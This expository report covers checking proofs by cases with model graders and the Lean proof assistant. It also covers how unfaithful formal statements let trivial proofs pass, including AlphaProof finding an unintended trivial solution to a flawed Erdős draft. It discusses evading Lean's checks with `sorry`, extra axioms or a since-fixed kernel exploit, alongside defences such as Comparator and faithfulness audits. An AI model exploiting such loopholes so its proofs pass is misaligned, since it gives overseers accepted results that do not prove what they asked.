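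To reduce the false alarms, Naik and colleagues built a second set that makes 12 calls, including "Entailment Analysis", and accepts a proof if at least 8 of them approve. With GPT-OSS-120B, it accepted 14% of the faulty proofs in IMO-GradingBench and rejected 14% of the correct ones, although the researchers had used some of these proofs to tune it. Under this rule, a proof still passes if four calls find a missing case and the other eight approve. A better rule might reject a proof whenever one call produces a witness that another call can confirm.

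Other verifiers can also accept incomplete proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 disagreements between its verifier and GPT-5.4 and found its verifier wrong in 13. In 10 of those 13, the verifier had accepted a faulty proof, and many of these proofs followed a promising approach without completing it.

Strict checking can also lead to disputes about which cases a theorem allows. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) caught the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs in a small test, but it accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones. One rejected proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The theorem required only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which allows those entries to be zero. The human expert had assumed they were positive, as they usually are in that field. Under the first step of the coverage procedure,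 this is a real gap between the hypotheses and the proof. Adding "with positive diagonal entries" to the theorem would close it.

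## Does a proof assistant remove the problem?

A proof assistant such as Lean removes the problem for the theorem it is given, because it accepts a proof by cases only if every case has a proof. But someone first has to write the theorem in Lean's language, and they can get edge cases wrong when they do.

### How Lean checks the cases

A Lean proof starts with the theorem as its goal, and each command, or tactic, either proves a goal or replaces it with others. The tactic `by_cases h : P` creates one goal in which P is true and one in which P is false. The tactic `interval_cases n` finds lower and upper bounds for the integer n and creates a goal for each integer in that range. The following proof that n ≤ n² for every natural number n is missing one branch.

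```lean
import Mathlib

example (n : ℕ) : n ≤ n ^ 2 := by
  by_cases h : 0 < n
  · nlinarith
```

The dot marks the branch for n > 0, which `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities, proves. Lean then reports an error:

```
unsolved goals
case neg
n : ℕ
h : ¬0 < n
⊢ n ≤ n ^ 2
```

The last line is the unproved goal, and the line above it gives the condition of the missing branch. The only natural number not greater than 0 is 0, so adding a branch for n = 0 completes the proof.

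Lean also allows proofs by pattern matching. It defines a natural number as either 0 or k + 1 for some natural number k, and the writer gives an argument for each form. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's textbook, explains that if the patterns miss a case, Lean raises an error that identifies it. Lean translates the patterns into a basic rule that requires a proof for each form. The kernel, Lean's core program for checking finished proofs, then checks the result independently.

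For any other split, the writer has to prove that the cases cover every possibility. For example, the faulty proof that n³ − n is always a multiple of 3 treats only remainders 0 and 1. To use those two cases in Lean, the writer would have to prove that every n leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3. That is false for n = 2, so the writer could not complete the proof.

Lean can also report missing cases when none are missing. Kusterer (2025), in *how to avoid wrong detection of missing cases in match?*, posted a function with a pattern for each number from 0 to 15. Lean accepted it with the hypothesis n ≤ 15 but reported missing cases with n < 16, which means the same thing. The second hypothesis also ruled out the numbers reported as missing, but Lean's pattern checker failed to derive this. An error like this takes the writer some time to deal with but doesn't make Lean accept an incomplete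 proof.

A writer can still get past an unproved goal with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning, or by declaring the missing fact as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, guard against both in a benchmark of 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their checking program, Comparator, accepts a submission only if it meets three conditions:

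- it proves exactly the given statement, with every definition in that statement unchanged;
- it uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, which excludes `sorry`;
- the kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from scratch.

A proof that passes the check covers every case of the theorem as formally stated, provided that the kernel and Comparator have no bugs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, mentions one kernel exploit that Lean's developers have since fixed.

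### How edge cases enter the statement

Lean's basic operations always return a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. The reference manual for Lean gives these conventions for natural numbers:

| Expression | Ordinary mathematics | Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest natural number | 0 or 1, depending on the author | 0 |
| 8 − 20 | −12 | 0 |
| 5 / 0 | undefined | 0 |

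Lean's library Mathlib also sets x/0 = 0 for fractions and real numbers. This convention saves work because identities such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, an example the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), hold without the condition c ≠ 0. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, notes that the convention is consistent, although nearly all mathematicians use the ordinary definition of division. But a statement that looks right can mean something else when the denominator is 0.

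First, a translation can be false at a value the author never worried about. The identity

(n − 1)² + 2n = n² + 1

is true for every integer, including 0, where both sides are 1. If n is a natural number in Lean, then 0 − 1 = 0, so at n = 0 the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Declaring n as an integer repairs the statement.

A translation can also be true for a trivial reason. Suppose the task is to show that for every n ≥ 1 there are natural numbers x and y with

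1/n = 1/x + 1/y.

The intended solution is x = n + 1 and y = n(n + 1). If the fractions are rational numbers in Lean, x = n and y = 0 also work, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. Lean will accept this second solution as a complete proof unless the statement requires x and y to be positive.

An added hypothesis can exclude the hard case. For the claim that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is composite for every n ≥ 2, a translator might introduce k for half of n and add the hypothesis n = 2k. The formal theorem then covers only the easy case, even n, and Lean will accept a short proof that never addresses odd n.

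All three translations are unfaithful, meaning they misrepresent the original statement. The checking instructions in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) separate faithfulness from whether the statement is true or its proof succeeds. They also allow a third verdict for when the original wording has several reasonable readings.

### Documented cases

One error in the *Formal Conjectures* collection involved a question from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. Let A and B be sets of integers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements. Must some sum a + b, with a in A and b in B, be composite? The Lean version covered every N ≥ 1. At N = 1, both sets must be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. This refutes the formal statement but does not answer Green's question, which implicitly concerns large N.

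Another error made a condition impossible to satisfy. A definition required all coefficients of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean assigns a coefficient to every power of x, and the coefficients above the polynomial's degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem that assumed a polynomial met it would have been vacuously true.

*Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, found a trivial, unintended solution to a draft of Erdős Problem 918. The problem concerns infinite graphs and the three smallest infinite sizes, ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give any two linked points different colours. The draft asked for a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which any ℵ₁ points, with all the links between them, have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀.

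The answer to the draft is no, by a short argument. Take any ℵ₁ points of such a graph and colour them with ℵ₀ colours. There are more points than colours, so some colour must appear on ℵ₁ points. No two of those points are linked, so they have chromatic number 1 instead of ℵ₀. The word "exactly" in the draft created this edge case, which decided the question. One of the original sources has "at most ℵ₀" instead, and this argument doesn't settle that version.

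In Erdős Problem 728, the fault was in the informal source. The problem asks for natural numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! and a + b > n + C log n. For any ε below 1, a = b = n works once n is large, because both products equal n!·n! and 2n is greater than n + C log n. The corrected version also requires ε to be small and a + b to exceed n by at most a constant multiple of log n.

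According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that Harmonic's theorem prover, Aristotle, had a proof. The problem's statement on the Erdős problems website was still vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. People regarded the problem as fully resolved only after Aristotle produced a further formal proof on 6 January.

An unwanted hypothesis in a formal statement can be harmless. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 initially had one, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the proof also established the theorem without that hypothesis.

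### Finding unfaithful statements

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. In 140 of them, the translator had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats types and operations, such as counting 0 as a natural number or stopping subtraction at 0. Unstated conventions in the source, such as "for large N", accounted for 23. An audit of 100 statements in the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Four were impossible to prove as written, three were weaker than intended, and seven differed slightly in meaning from the originals but were at least as hard.

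For *MA-ProofBench*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts translate each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it. The Lean statements also include nondegeneracy conditions that textbooks leave unstated. For example, one problem asks for a proof that, in a certain kind of space, every closed convex set contains a point nearest to any given point. This is false for the empty set, so the Lean version requires the set to be nonempty.

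Experts can still miss such conditions, as they did when they accepted 22 geometry translations that Shen and colleagues' prover later refuted. Running a prover on both a statement and its negation, as the *Formal Conjectures* team does, catches many statements that are false at 0. A trivially true statement has no counterexample to find, but a very short proof of a supposedly hard problem is a good reason to reread the statement. *Formal Conjectures* also contains 2,144 small test statements, many of which check that a definition gives the expected results in simple cases.

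### How reliably can models translate proofs?

*Formal Conjectures* gives recent figures for 100 statements that were not open problems. Lean had to accept a complete proof of each.

| System | One response, no tools | With Lean and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |

Only half of these statements are research results. The rest are textbook theorems and simpler supporting facts, so a score of 68% could include as few as 18 of the 50 research results. The figures also don't measure translation alone, because some models may not have received the known informal proof and may have had to find the argument themselves.

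Success rates on university analysis are much lower. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 proved 16% of the undergraduate problems and 5% of the doctoral-level ones in Lean, with eight attempts at each. The most common failures were references to library theorems that don't exist and unfinished proofs. Lean rejects both, so neither produces a false result.

None of these figures measures how often an accepted Lean proof follows the informal proof it is supposed to translate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) assesses this separately by prompting a judge to compare the strategy and main intermediate claims of the two proofs. *FaithSieve* (2026) checks individual steps, including whether the Lean version makes the same case split or rules out the same branch. A model makes these comparisons, so it may overlook a missing case, as other model graders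 do.

### A silent repair

van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, describe a gap that disappeared in translation. GPT-5.4 Pro had drafted a proof for Erdős Problem 650. The problem takes a set of positive integers with largest member M and an open interval from x to x + 2M, and asks how many members one can match with different multiples in the interval.

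The main case assigns each member a of the set two consecutive multiples of a, one in each half of the interval. Their difference is a, so different members get different pairs. This fails if x is a multiple of M, because the second multiple is then the endpoint x + 2M, which the open interval excludes. A separate case therefore matches M with the midpoint, x + M, and gives the other members pairs that avoid this point.

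The draft's rule for a member a that divides the midpoint was faulty because it could give two members the same pair. An obvious choice of pair, the multiples of a on either side of the midpoint, has the same kind of fault. For the set {3, 6, 9} and x = 0, the midpoint is 9, and both 3 and 6 get the pair 6 and 12.

Aristotle changed the rule and completed the Lean proof. In the example, the new rule assigns the pair 3 and 15 to the number 3. The researchers noticed the gap in the draft only after the formal proof was finished, and they had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to learn why it worked.

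This was good for the theorem, but it would be a problem for grading. If a grader gave full marks to every informal proof that a system could turn into an accepted Lean proof, this draft would have passed with its gap intact. Translation can also lose a case that the informal proof covers. If a translation of a complete proof about n⁴ + 4ⁿ added the hypothesis n = 2k, it could omit the odd case, and Lean would report no error.

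### The cost of a formal proof

Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose, and formal versions can be long. The Lean file for Problem 650 has 1,116 lines. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports 3,988 to 14,592 lines for each of three targets from recent research papers. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a proof may rely on standard results missing from Mathlib, and that formalising those can take more work than formalising the argument. Some theorems are difficult even to state with Mathlib's current definitions.

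Careful human review also takes a lot of expert time. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a round of the First Proof project in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 informal solutions, with two or three referees for each. Referees have to repeat that work for every new system, while Lean can check another proof of the same statement without a new panel of experts.

A compromise that takes less work is to formalise only the case split. The writer states the theorem and the condition for each case in Lean, proves that the conditions cover everything, and leaves `sorry` in each branch. Lean will still report an uncovered case, and a human can read the branches in prose. As with an SMT solver, though, the conditions have to be the ones the arguments need, because Lean hasn't checked the branches.
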